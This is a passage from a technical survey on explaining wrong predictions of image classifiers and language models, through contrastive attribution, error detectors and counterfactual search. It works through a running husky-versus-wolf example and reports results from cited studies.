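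The husky example shows how an explanation's size depends on the margin. Suppose each feature can vary by up to 0.25. The gap between "wolf" and "husky" is 0.5, and varying the snow changes it by at most 0.375, while varying the collar changes it by at most 0.25. Neither is enough to change the prediction, but together they are, so the explanation has to hold one of them fixed. For the husky without a collar, the gap is 1.5, which no permitted change can close, so the explanation is empty even though the prediction is just as wrong. A large explanation is therefore a sign of a fragile prediction, and fragile predictions are wrong more often, but a confident error can have a very small explanation.

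### Whether attributions scatter on errors

Many researchers have suspected that attributions concentrate on the relevant part of the input when a model is right and spread out when it is wrong. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes this pattern in two brain-scan classifiers. On confident, correct predictions of a tumour, the highlighted area sat on the lesion, while on errors it tended to scatter or shift away from it. This is a visual observation, and the errors were also the predictions the classifiers were most uncertain about.

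*On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2023) gives a similar example from the language model Falcon-40B. When asked which Mediterranean island the resort town of Sliema is on, the model correctly answered Malta, and the attributions concentrated on "town" and "island". When asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, it answered Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace, and the attributions spread over the whole question.

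The two attribution charts illustrate a hypothesis that mostly failed as a way to detect errors. The researchers trained detectors to recognise wrong answers from different kinds of data and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors that used attributions were close to 0.5 more than half the time. Those that used the model's internal attention scores did better, reaching 0.81 for Falcon-40B on questions about birthplaces.

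Two studies of related internal quantities also have conflicting results. Both use entropy, which is low when a quantity concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads over many. *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (2024) measured how strongly the internal values at each prompt token pointed to a given answer. The entropy was lower for true answers than for false ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC just over 0.75 in two of the model's layers.

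*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) measured attention entropy in three language models. The AUROC was between 0.866 and 0.941 on the HaluEval-QA question set, but the best values on three other datasets ranged from 0.489 to 0.774. The signal may be so strong on HaluEval-QA because it supplies supporting information with each question. When a model has to answer from what it learned in training, there may be no particular part of the prompt for it to attend to.

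The few results conflict. These studies measured how concentrated the explanations were, which is only one way explanations could differ. None tested whether repeated explanations of the same prediction agree less often when the prediction is wrong. A scattered map is a reason to check an answer, but a concentrated map is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Detecting errors from explanations

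A detector can flag a new prediction without knowing its expected output, but it still has to learn from earlier predictions that someone has marked right or wrong.

Wu and colleagues trained detectors on the size of each explanation and the classifier's confidence. For each dataset, they used 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions, keeping 300 of the 1,000 for testing. The detectors were right 82% of the time for handwritten digits and 73% for traffic signs. Explanation size alone was competitive with confidence alone. This is a modest result, because confidence takes almost no time to compute, while each explanation took about half a minute or more.

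Real errors are also rarer than in this test. The digit network was about 94% accurate, so 1,000 ordinary predictions would include about 62 errors. If the detector were 82% accurate on both kinds of prediction, it would flag about 51 of those errors along with 169 correct predictions, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, isolated the contribution of the explanations more carefully. They used LIME and SHAP, another method that fits a simple model around one input, to score each word in a question and its accompanying text. They added up the scores for each type of word, such as proper nouns in the question, and trained a detector on 500 examples from each new dataset. For comparison, they trained a second detector on the same information without the explanation scores.

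The largest gain came on SQuAD-Adv, a dataset designed to fool question-answering models by ending each passage with a sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. With LIME scores, the detector correctly judged 70.3% of the model's answers, compared with 63.6% without them and 62.6% for a simple confidence threshold. If the model answered only the quarter of questions that the detector rated most likely to be answered correctly, its average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 92.3 with LIME and 82.9 without it.

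On four other datasets, LIME improved the detector's accuracy by only about 1 or 2 percentage points. Explanations probably helped more on SQuAD-Adv because many of its errors have the same cause, so the detector could learn what the scores look like when the added sentence has misled the model.

The detector trained on SQuAD-Adv didn't transfer to other kinds of error. Ye and Durrett tested it on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that often require several steps of reasoning. It ranked answers by reliability less well than the model's own confidence did, scoring 71.4 against 75.7.

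## Attributing the gap between the wrong and the expected output

Single-output attribution explains one logit at a time, so the reader of a wrong prediction has to compare one chart for the predicted output with another for the expected output. Contrastive attribution instead applies an ordinary attribution method to the logit difference, which is the logit of the wrong output minus the logit of the expected output. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies this method to language model failures. Researchers who copy internal values from one run of a model into another often measure the effect by the same difference.

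In the running example, the scores are the differences between rows of weights worked out earlier, and they add up to the gap between the logits:

| Question | Snow | Pointed ears | Collar | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why "wolf" rather than "husky"? | 1.5 | 0 | -1.0 | 0.5 |
| Why "wolf" rather than "cat"? | 3.0 | 0.5 | -1.0 | 2.5 |

A positive score means the feature favoured "wolf" over the foil, so the snow accounts for the error and the collar worked against it. The scores don't show whether a feature raised one logit or lowered the other. For example, snow's score of 3.0 against "cat" combines the 2.0 it added to the "wolf" logit with the 1.0 it took away from the "cat" logit.

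### Three methods with a foil added

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) adapted three common methods in this way for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens and have to get both grammar and meaning right. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually gives the highest score to "from", the last word before the prediction. That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why GPT-2 chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". The contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

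A language model represents each token i as a list of numbers x_i, called an embedding. In the table below, q(t) is the model's score for the fact, q(f) is its score for the foil, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to x_i.

| Method | Ordinary score | Contrastive score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | size of ∇q(t) | size of ∇[q(t) − q(f)] |
| Gradient times input | x_i · ∇q(t) | x_i · ∇[q(t) − q(f)] |
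| Input erasure | drop in q(t) when x_i is set to zero | drop in q(t) − q(f) when x_i is set to zero |

The size of a gradient here is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Erasure measures the effect of removing a token, which the gradient methods only estimate, but it requires running the model again for every token.

The husky classifier is linear and has one number per feature, so gradient times input and erasure both give 1.5, 0 and -1.0. For instance, erasing the snow moves the gap from 0.5 to -1.0, a change of 1.5. The gradient norm gives 1.5, 0 and 1.0. Without the minus sign, a reader couldn't tell whether the collar helped to cause the error or counteracted it. Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of their user study for this reason.

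It is safer to subtract the logits first and then explain the difference than to explain each output separately and subtract the finished scores. Either order works for gradient times input and erasure, but subtracting finished scores fails for the gradient norm. The collar's weight has an absolute value of 0.5 for both "wolf" and "husky", so subtracting the norms gives 0, although the collar moves the gap by 1.0. Heat-maps that hide negative evidence have a similar problem.

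### The loss as a comparison with every rival

One can explain the loss on the expected output instead of choosing a pair of outputs. The gradient of this loss compares the expected output with all the others, even though the formula for the loss seems to involve only the expected output.

Let z_k be the logit of output k, p_k its probability and e the expected output. The loss is −ln p_e, which the definition of softmax turns into

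L = ln(Σ_k exp(z_k)) − z_e.

The gradient of the first term is Σ_k p_k ∇z_k, the average of the logits' gradients weighted by probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the second term's gradient, ∇z_e, equals Σ_k p_k ∇z_e. Combining the two sums gives

∇L = Σ_k p_k ∇(z_k − z_e).

The term for the expected output itself is zero, which leaves one logit difference for each rival, multiplied by that rival's probability. For the husky, there are two rivals:

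| Comparison | Probability of the rival | Snow | Pointed ears | Collar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf minus husky | 0.59 | 1.5 | 0 | -1.0 |
| Cat minus husky | 0.05 | -1.5 | -0.5 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.82 | -0.02 | -0.59 |

Because "cat" has so little probability, the last row is nearly the first row multiplied by 0.59. The scores in the last row don't add up to the loss of 1.02, because they measure how quickly the loss would change if a feature changed slightly.

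Explaining the loss is therefore almost the same as explaining the logit difference when the model is confidently wrong. The two explanations can be quite different for a language model. Suppose the wrong token has a probability of 0.2, the expected token 0.1, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.7. Most of the weight then falls on those other tokens, which the model didn't produce. The loss is better for explaining why the expected token wasn't more probable, and the logit difference is better for explaining why this particular wrong token beat it.

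*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) uses the loss to add a foil to Grad-CAM. A late layer of an image classifier produces a stack of maps, each recording where some learned pattern appears in the photograph. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of one class's logit with respect to that map, combines the weighted maps and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The contrastive version uses the gradient of the loss instead, with the foil as the label. For a photograph of a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the bird's body, while the contrastive version with "flamingo" as the foil highlights its neck.

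Prabhushankar and colleagues present the result as an answer to "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" By the derivation above, it compares "flamingo" with every other class, so it answers their question only to the extent that "spoonbill" holds most of the remaining probability. They also took a photograph of a dog and a cat that the network labelled "bull mastiff" and used "bull mastiff" as the foil, and the map highlighted the cat. The derivation explains this odd result, because when the label is the predicted class, the loss compares that class with every rival, and the map highlights whatever kept its probability below 1.

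They also tried numerical foils, using a network that rates image quality from 0 to 1. It scored a distorted picture of a lighthouse at 0.58, and they asked why the score wasn't 0.75 or 1. The loss is the squared error (P − Q)², where P is the prediction and Q the foil. Its gradient is 2(P − Q)∇P, so for a single score, changing the foil can only rescale the map or reverse its signs. Their maps for 0.75 and 1 highlighted different regions, however, probably because this network scores small patches of the picture separately, and a patch's score can fall between the two foils.

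### Logits and probabilities

A single logit is a strange thing to explain, because a classifier's behaviour doesn't depend on the logits' absolute values. Wang and Wang show this with a linear classifier in *Why Not Other Classes?*. In the running example, suppose someone adds 10 to the weight for pointed ears in all three rows. The logits become 13.0, 12.5 and 10.5, but every probability stays the same, for this photograph and for any other. An attribution of the "wolf" logit would now give the ears 11.5 of the 13.0 points, while an attribution of the difference between the "wolf" and "husky" logits would still give them 0.

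Wang and Wang propose subtracting a weighted average of the other classes' scores from the score of the class being explained. The weight of each other class s is

α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t),

where t is the class being explained. For "wolf", the weights are 0.88 for "husky" and 0.12 for "cat", and the result is 1.68 for snow, 0.06 for ears and -1.0 for the collar. They prove that for gradient methods this is equivalent to explaining the probability of the class. The two differ only by a factor of p_t(1 − p_t), which is 0.24 here. Multiplying by it gives 0.41, 0.01 and -0.24, the scores for the probability of "wolf" in the previous section. For the probability of the expected output, the scores are those of the loss with the signs reversed, multiplied by that probability.

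They compare this with two simpler choices. Subtracting the plain average of the other classes has little effect when there are many of them. With 200 bird species, the map was almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM. Subtracting only the strongest other class ignores the rest.

This matters in practice because classifiers written in PyTorch, a popular programming library, usually output logits. Wang and Wang point out that common explanation tools therefore often explain the logit, even with methods designed for probabilities. Two people could use the same method on the same photograph and get different maps without knowing why.

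In one of their examples, which is a real error, a classifier gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.73 for "northern fulmar" and 0.22 for "black-footed albatross". Blurring the pixels that ordinary Grad-CAM scored as evidence against "albatross" should have raised the probability of that class, but it fell below 0.05. When they instead blurred the pixels that the weighted version scored as evidence against "albatross", the probability rose to 0.84. Most of the bird supported both classes but supported "fulmar" more, which explaining the "albatross" logit alone couldn't show.

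The researchers repeated this kind of test on five datasets of similar-looking things, such as birds and cars, using photographs where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. On the birds, that class held 29% of the top two classes' combined probability. Its share rose to 41% when they kept only the regions that ordinary Grad-CAM scored in its favour and blurred the rest, but it also rose, to 42%, when they kept only the regions scored against it. The signs on the ordinary map were therefore almost no guide to the choice between the two classes. With the weighted version, the share rose to 78% when they kept the regions scored in the class's favour and fell to 14% when they kept those scored against it. The test somewhat favours the weighted version, which was designed to explain probabilities, because the test measures probabilities. Still, changing the photographs and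 running the classifier again gives better evidence than judging how the maps look.

### Classes that the classifier confuses

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues) discusses a photograph of a screwdriver that a classifier labelled "syringe", with a probability of 0.50 against 0.38 for "screwdriver". The ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the two classes were almost identical, but the paper's method, CWOX, highlighted the shaft for "syringe" and the handle for "screwdriver".

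CWOX first runs the classifier on its training images and lists the most likely classes for each. Classes that often appear together in these lists form a "confusion cluster". A cluster might contain cellos and violins, which look alike, or computer mice and keyboards, which tend to be in the same photographs. For a new photograph, CWOX sorts the most likely classes into these clusters. It makes a heat-map for each cluster and subtracts the map for the other clusters. Within each cluster, it then makes a map for each class, subtracts the map for the cluster's other classes, and keeps only the positive values. In a photograph of a cello beside a guitar, the first subtraction separates the two instruments, and the second highlights the bottom of the cello's body as the part that makes it look more like a cello than a violin.

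Xie and colleagues tested the maps by deleting the highest-scoring pixels first. If a map shows what favours one class over its rivals, the probability of that class should fall quickly while those of its rivals rise. They combined the two effects into one score and measured the area under its curve, where lower is better. On 10,000 photographs, the average area for Grad-CAM on one classifier was 0.0075 when they explained each class separately and 0.0058 with CWOX.

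In the CWOX user study, 60 postgraduates with experience of image classifiers and 60 first-year students without it saw pairs of maps and had to match them to two easily confused labels. Guessing would be right half the time. With separate maps, the postgraduates matched 45% correctly and the first-years 40%. An earlier contrastive method raised this to 57% and 51%, and CWOX raised it to 83% and 75%. However, people can match maps to labels using general knowledge. In one pair, only one map highlighted a red cross, so it clearly belonged to "ambulance" rather than "police van". The results show that people can tell the maps apart, which is necessary for understanding an error, but they could do this even if the maps weren't faithful.

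The image methods differ in what they compare and in how well researchers have tested them:

| Method | Comparison | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive Grad-CAM (Prabhushankar and colleagues) | The foil against all other classes, weighted by probability | Selected pictures |
| Weighted contrast (Wang and Wang) | A chosen class against all other classes, weighted by probability | Blurring tests on five datasets |
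| CWOX (Xie and colleagues) | Each likely class against the others in its cluster | Deletion tests and a study of 120 people |

None of these methods was built specifically for errors with a known answer. CWOX makes a map for the expected output only if it is among the classifier's most likely classes, and the maps don't compare it directly with the prediction if the two are in different clusters. The logit difference has neither restriction. But a foil that looks nothing like the fact may not add much. For the bull mastiff, most of the 999 possible foils gave the same map of the dog's face. Only similar breeds gave a more specific map, such as one of the snout when the foil was "boxer".

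### Projecting onto the difference

The methods so far change the quantity that gets explained. Jacovi and colleagues change the model's internal representation of the input instead. This is h, the list of numbers that the encoder passes to the final layer. Subtracting the foil's row of weights in that layer from the fact's row gives a new list, u. If there is no bias, the logit difference is u · h, so u is the only direction in h that affects the choice between the two classes. The projection keeps the part of h that lies along u and removes everything else:

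C(h) = [(u · h) / (u · u)] u.

For the husky, h is (1, 1, 1) and u is (1.5, 0, -1.0), so u · h is 0.5, u · u is 3.25, and C(h) is about (0.23, 0, -0.15). If we put C(h) into the final layer, the logits for "wolf" and "husky" fall from 3.0 and 2.5 to about 0.54 and 0.04. C has removed the ears and everything else that the two classes shared, but the gap is still exactly 0.5.

To find out which words in a text mattered, Jacovi and colleagues replace each candidate with a mask, a token that stands for a missing word, and run the model again. Their measure of contrastive behaviour is

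δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil),

where p stands for the probabilities before masking and q for those afterwards. Dividing by the sum of the two probabilities removes the influence of all other classes. In the running example, "wolf" has 62% of the probability that it shares with "husky". Removing the snow reduces this to 27%, so δ is 0.35. Removing the ears changes nothing, and removing the collar gives -0.20. Each fraction depends only on the logit difference, which the projection preserves, so the measure comes out the same with or without the projection.

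The researchers tested the method on models whose reason for their answers was known. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They added a word to the start of each hypothesis that revealed whether the example belonged to one particular class, such as "Indeed" for entailment and "Though" for the other two classes. The trained models were over 97% accurate. On 1,000 examples for each of three models, the method ranked the added word first when it should have, and another word first otherwise, between 96% and 98.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the method is faithful, although models this accurate make few errors to explain.

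One can also hold the feature fixed and compare foils. In a dataset of short biographies labelled with professions, 9% of the paralegals are men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. When a model predicted "paralegal", masking names and pronouns reduced that class's share by an average of 10.5 percentage points with "attorney" as the foil, 1.2 points with "accountant" and 0.02 with "composer". An engineer who suspects that a feature is harmful can use this comparison to see which confusions it is likely to cause.

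### Errors in language inference

Jacovi and colleagues then applied the method to real mistakes, with the model's wrong answer as the fact and the gold label as the foil. They masked each word and each pair of neighbouring words in the hypothesis, and reported the word or pair with the highest score. They did this for each possible foil and without a foil.

In the four examples they show, the ordinary explanation, which names no foil, always matched one of the contrastive explanations, usually the one with the gold label as the foil. They suggest that the ordinary explanation may have an implicit foil. That is good news for people who use ordinary explanations, but it also means naming the gold label often added nothing. One can't tell which foil is implicit in an ordinary explanation without also running the contrastive ones.

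In the exception, the premise describes three men in blue jerseys trying to score a goal in a soccer match. The hypothesis is "Some men with jerseys are in a bar, watching a soccer match." The model answered "neutral", which didn't match the gold label. Jacovi and colleagues think the model may have been right, since the premise doesn't show whether other men are watching in a bar. They also consider "bar" a sensible reason for choosing "neutral" over "entailment". They suggest contrastive explanations might help find label errors, though they didn't test this.

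Naming the foil did change the explanation for one of the biographies, which describes a top medicine student who had a patient die under her watch. The model predicted "physician", while the gold label was "surgeon". When "physician" was compared with all other professions together, the most important words were "top medicine". Surgeons study medicine too, so these words don't explain the mistake. With "surgeon" as the foil, the most important words were "patients died".

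Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this error analysis with a handful of examples. They don't measure how often the gold-label foil changes the explanation, or whether the new explanation leads anyone to a fix. "Patients died" is a more specific clue than "top medicine", but it is unclear what an engineer should do about it.

### A test with grammar

Yin and Neubig tested explanation methods on grammar because the relevant evidence is known in advance. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" makes "themselves" correct and "herself" incorrect. They took 12 sets of paired correct and incorrect sentences from BLiMP, a standard collection, and wrote rules to find the deciding word in each sentence. They then checked how highly each explanation method ranked that word for GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. The summary score is the average of 1 divided by the word's rank,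 so it is 1 if the deciding word always comes first.

For GPT-2, adding a foil raised this score from 0.57 to 0.60 for the gradient norm, from 0.58 to 0.64 for gradient times input, and from 0.61 to 0.65 for erasure. The largest gain was for erasure on GPT-Neo, from 0.64 to 0.71. These improvements are modest, and the starting point was weak. Ranking the words at random scored 0.58 for GPT-2, so the two gradient methods were no better than chance without a foil.

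The effect of a foil varies widely between kinds of grammar, which the averages don't show. For pronouns that have to match someone's gender, as in "Katherine can't help herself", a foil raised the score of gradient times input on GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.79. For nouns that have to match the word before them, as in "this mouse" rather than "this mice", it lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.51. The ordinary method tends to highlight the last word before the prediction, which happens to be the right word here. Yin and Neubig found that foils generally helped more when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

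The advantage mostly disappears for wrong predictions. The published version of Yin and Neubig's paper separates the sentences where GPT-2 gave the correct word a higher probability than the incorrect one from those where it did the reverse. The table gives the average number of other words that an explanation ranked above the deciding word, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-2 right, no foil | GPT-2 right, with foil | GPT-2 wrong, no foil | GPT-2 wrong, with foil |
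| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 1.45 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| Gradient times input | 1.44 | 1.25 | 1.72 | 1.27 |
| Erasure | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.30 | 1.71 |

The foil improved all three methods when GPT-2 was right, but when GPT-2 was wrong it improved one and made two worse. This may not count against the foil, because the test, though reasonable for correct predictions, is a poor one for errors. It scores an explanation on whether it finds the word that *should* have determined the prediction. If GPT-2 predicted "herself" because it ignored "teenagers", a faithful explanation shouldn't highlight "teenagers".

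### Predicting what the model will do

Their user study avoids this problem by asking people to predict GPT-2's output, whether or not it is correct. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence, usually with an explanation, and picked which of two next words GPT-2 was more likely to have produced. GPT-2 was wrong in exactly half of the cases, so always picking the correct word would score 50%. The students gave 4,000 answers. The table, from the preprint by Yin and Neubig, shows the percentage that matched GPT-2's output.

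| Explanation | All cases | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 |
| Gradient times input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 |
| Gradient times input, with foil | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 |

Adding a foil improved overall accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, which was borderline significant (p = 0.050). In the cases where GPT-2 was wrong, the highest accuracy was 52.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Raw average accuracy in these cases was 2.5 to 5 points higher with foils. However, the effect was not significant in a statistical model that allowed for differences between students and between word pairs (p = 0.46), and the estimate was slightly negative. So the study doesn't establish that naming a foil helps people anticipate errors.

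The students called 64.9% of the contrastive explanations useful, compared with 46.5% of the ordinary erasure explanations. This 18-point gain in perceived usefulness was far larger than the gain in the students' accuracy, which was 1.5 points.

### When the foil makes little difference

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested whether contrastive explanations are closer than non-contrastive ones to the explanations people give. They asked annotators to highlight the words in 100 biographies that showed why someone was, for example, a nurse, or a nurse rather than a physician. When the question included an alternative (a foil), annotators highlighted about four words instead of eight, but the two sets of highlights agreed about as well as those of different annotators answering the same question. Explanations of the models' predictions also matched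 the human highlights about equally well with or without a foil. The agreement scores differed by at most 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

For classifiers with two classes, the ordinary and contrastive explanations were practically identical, with a correlation above 0.99. This is probably because the loss gradient pushes one logit up and the other down by the same amount at every training step, so the two rows of weights tend to become negatives of each other. Subtracting one row from the other then doubles every score without changing the pattern. In such a classifier, explaining the predicted class also explains why the model didn't predict the expected one.

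The choice between similar foils can also matter little. Yin and Neubig computed explanations for frequent words with 10,000 different foils and grouped the foils that gave similar results. When the fact was "he", for example, "she", "her" and "herself" were in the same group. Someone unsure which correct wording to use as the foil may therefore get much the same explanation from any of them, provided that they all differ from the error in the same way. The groups also offered a clue to why GPT-2 sometimes produced a pronoun of the wrong gender. In those cases, the influential words were often a gender-neutral name or names and pronouns of the other gender.

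### What subtraction doesn't fix

Evidence that both outputs share cancels out in the difference, so a score of 0 can mean that a feature had no effect on either output or that it had the same effect on both, as the pointed ears did. Printing the two single-output scores next to the difference shows which is the case.

The result also has every weakness of the underlying attribution method, including its dependence on the choice of reference input. The scores in this section compare the photograph with an input in which every feature is 0. If the reference were a photograph of bare snow, with a snow value of 1, the gap at the reference would already be 1.5. Snow would then get a score of 0, and the chart would contain only the collar, at -1.0. The classifier and the error would be the same, but the explanation would omit the main cause.

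Some methods draw outlines that barely depend on the model, as Adebayo and colleagues found. Their maps for "wolf" and "husky" would be nearly the same, and subtracting one from the other would leave little except noise. Subtraction also makes a good method less precise if it estimates its scores from random samples, as LIME does. Suppose it estimates the ears' contribution as 1.6 for "wolf" and 1.4 for "husky", when the true value is 1.5 for both. Each estimate is off by only about 7%, but their difference is 0.2 instead of 0, an error equal to 40% of the whole gap. Using the same random samples for both outputs cancels some of these errors, and repeating the calculation with new samples shows how much noise is left.

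## Changing the input until the expected output appears

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input on which the model gives a different output, while attribution explains the gap between the wrong and the expected output for the original input. If the right answer is known, one can search for the smallest change that makes the model give the expected output. Erasure also changes the input, but it deletes one feature at a time and measures the effect, whereas a counterfactual search looks for a change that produces the expected output.

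In the running example, the logit difference between "wolf" and "husky" is 1.5 times the snow value minus the collar value. With the collar at 1, the classifier therefore outputs "husky" once the snow value falls below 2/3. If we remove the ears instead, the classifier still outputs "wolf".

### The search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, express the search as an optimisation problem:

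min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, x′ the changed one, f(x′) the model's score for x′, and y′ the desired score. The first term penalises the gap between f(x′) and y′, and the second penalises the distance between x′ and x. In practice, the search solves for x′ with λ fixed, then increases λ and solves again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The model's weights stay the same.

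Their paper is about people affected by automated decisions, who might want to know what would have led to a better outcome. For a wrong prediction, the expected output determines the target. Suppose f is the logit difference between "wolf" and "husky", y′ is -0.1 (just past the tie), and d is the sum of the absolute changes. With λ = 1, the best solution lowers the snow to about 0.82 and the output is still "wolf", because getting closer to the target would increase d by more than it would reduce the penalty for missing the target. With λ = 10, the snow falls to 0.62 and the output becomes "husky".

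Raising the collar above 1.5 also corrects the output, so the explanation depends on how one measures distance. If d is the sum of the absolute changes, changing the snow gives the smaller distance, 1/3 compared with 1/2 for the collar. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest tie lowers the snow to 0.77 and raises the collar to 1.15. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies in the data. If collars varied five times as much as snow, changing the collar would then give the smaller distance.

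So a counterfactual that changes only the collar doesn't show that the snow was harmless. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about discrimination. If a counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race alone doesn't show that race was irrelevant. They start the search from several random points and suggest presenting the different results together. When the prediction was wrong, someone then has to judge which results reveal a fault. Both do in the husky example, because a model should recognise a husky without a more prominent collar or less snow.

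A search can change a text by deleting words. Wachter and colleagues describe an earlier method by Martens and Provost that removes words from a web page until a classifier no longer labels it "adult". If that label was wrong, the removed words are a counterfactual explanation of the error. The method can't add words, so it can't explain an error caused by something missing from the page.

### What is present and what is missing

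*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses an idea from medicine to divide an explanation into two parts. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no chills or sputum, probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are "pertinent positives", and the missing chills and sputum are "pertinent negatives". For a classifier, a pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough to produce the same output, and a pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change it. For example, adding a short horizontal line at the top of one handwritten 3 made a network classify it as a 5.

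To find a pertinent negative δ, they minimise

c · max{s_fact − s_other, −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂².

s_fact is the score of the original output and s_other is the highest score of any other output, both computed after adding δ. The first term rewards raising another output's score relative to the original's, until it leads by κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress inputs and reconstruct them. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, so the last term penalises unrealistic changes.

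This search accepts whichever other output is easiest to reach, which may not be the expected one. In one example, a network rated an invoice as medium risk. The pertinent negative was that the supplier was not on a list of forbidden parties, since being on the list would have made the invoice high risk. If the correct rating had been "low", this would have explained why the network didn't choose "high" instead of why it didn't choose "low". Using the score of the expected output as s_other would restrict the search to that output.

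A pertinent negative also can't remove anything, so for the husky it could only be a stronger collar. The pertinent positive reveals more here, because snow alone gives a logit of 2.0 for "wolf" and 0.5 for "husky". The pertinent positive is more likely to show the cause when something misleading in the input led to the error.

Experts in the field judged the explanations for 45 invoices. They accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, compared with 86.6% of the explanations from LIME and 88.2% from another attribution method. These figures measure how plausible the experts found the explanations, and the invoices weren't selected for having wrong predictions. Dhurandhar and colleagues also report that every pertinent negative changed the output, which is expected because the search keeps only additions that change it.

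### Rules from a small decision tree

An explanation can also be a rule, such as "it would be 'husky' if snow were below 0.67". van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, get such rules from a decision tree, which sorts inputs by asking a series of questions about their features. For the husky, the method would work like this:

1. Collect or generate many inputs with different amounts of snow, ears and collar, and record the classifier's output for each.
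2. Train a decision tree to separate the inputs that get "husky" from all the others, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the photograph.
3. Find the leaf (an endpoint of the tree) that contains the photograph, and the nearest leaf labelled "husky".
4. Report the conditions that lead to the "husky" leaf but not to the photograph's leaf, combining any that concern the same feature.

Van der Waa and colleagues tried this with four kinds of classifier on three small datasets, about flowers, diabetes and heart disease, using the second most likely class as the foil. The explanations averaged 1.33 conditions, and the trees' agreement with the classifiers averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect. For three of the classifiers on the diabetes data, the method sometimes found no difference to report. The researchers didn't test the explanations on people.

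These rules describe the tree, which only approximates the classifier. In the running example, the boundary depends on snow and collar together, but an ordinary tree must use a separate cut-off for each. The nearest "husky" leaf may also cover only a few inputs or classify them badly. It is therefore worth testing the rule by changing the input according to it and running the original classifier on the result.

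### Swapping parts of images

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) takes its changes from a second photograph, one that the classifier assigns to the target class, because photographs don't come with a ready-made list of features like snow and ears. Partway through the paper's bird classifier, each photograph becomes a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding 512 numbers that describe part of the image. The method copies one cell from the second photograph over one cell of the first and runs the rest of the network. It tries all 2,401 possible swaps, keeps the one that most increases the probability of the target class, and repeats until the prediction changes. This took 7.4 swaps on average with a random target class and 5.3 with a similar species.

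When the method is used to explain an error, the target is the correct class. The classifier labelled one photograph of a red-winged blackbird "bronzed cowbird", and the method copied a red wing spot into it from another photograph of a red-winged blackbird. The spot was not clearly visible in the original photograph, which probably explains the error. An ordinary heat-map would have trouble showing this, as it would with the husky's missing collar.

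The most important cell to replace depended more on the target class than on the particular photograph. It was the same 78% of the time when Goyal and colleagues used different photographs of the same target class, but only 42% of the time when they used different target classes. But the replaced cell and the copied one showed the same part of the bird in only 20% of cases, and in one example the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs.

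Later methods address this problem and shorten the search. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, require both regions to contain the same part and draw on several photographs of the target class. They report that their explanations are 27% more semantically consistent than those of a competing method and about ten times faster to compute. *SCOUT* (2020) instead combines "discriminant" explanations, which show what separates two classes, and reports running 50 to 1,000 times faster than the previous best method. It evaluates the explanations with an image localisation task, which is easier to reproduce than a user study, and with machine teaching experiments, which test whether explanations help people learn a task.

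Goyal and colleagues swap features inside the network, so the edited photographs in their paper are only illustrations. A photograph of the same kind of bird with its red spot visible would test their explanation more directly.

### Editing concepts

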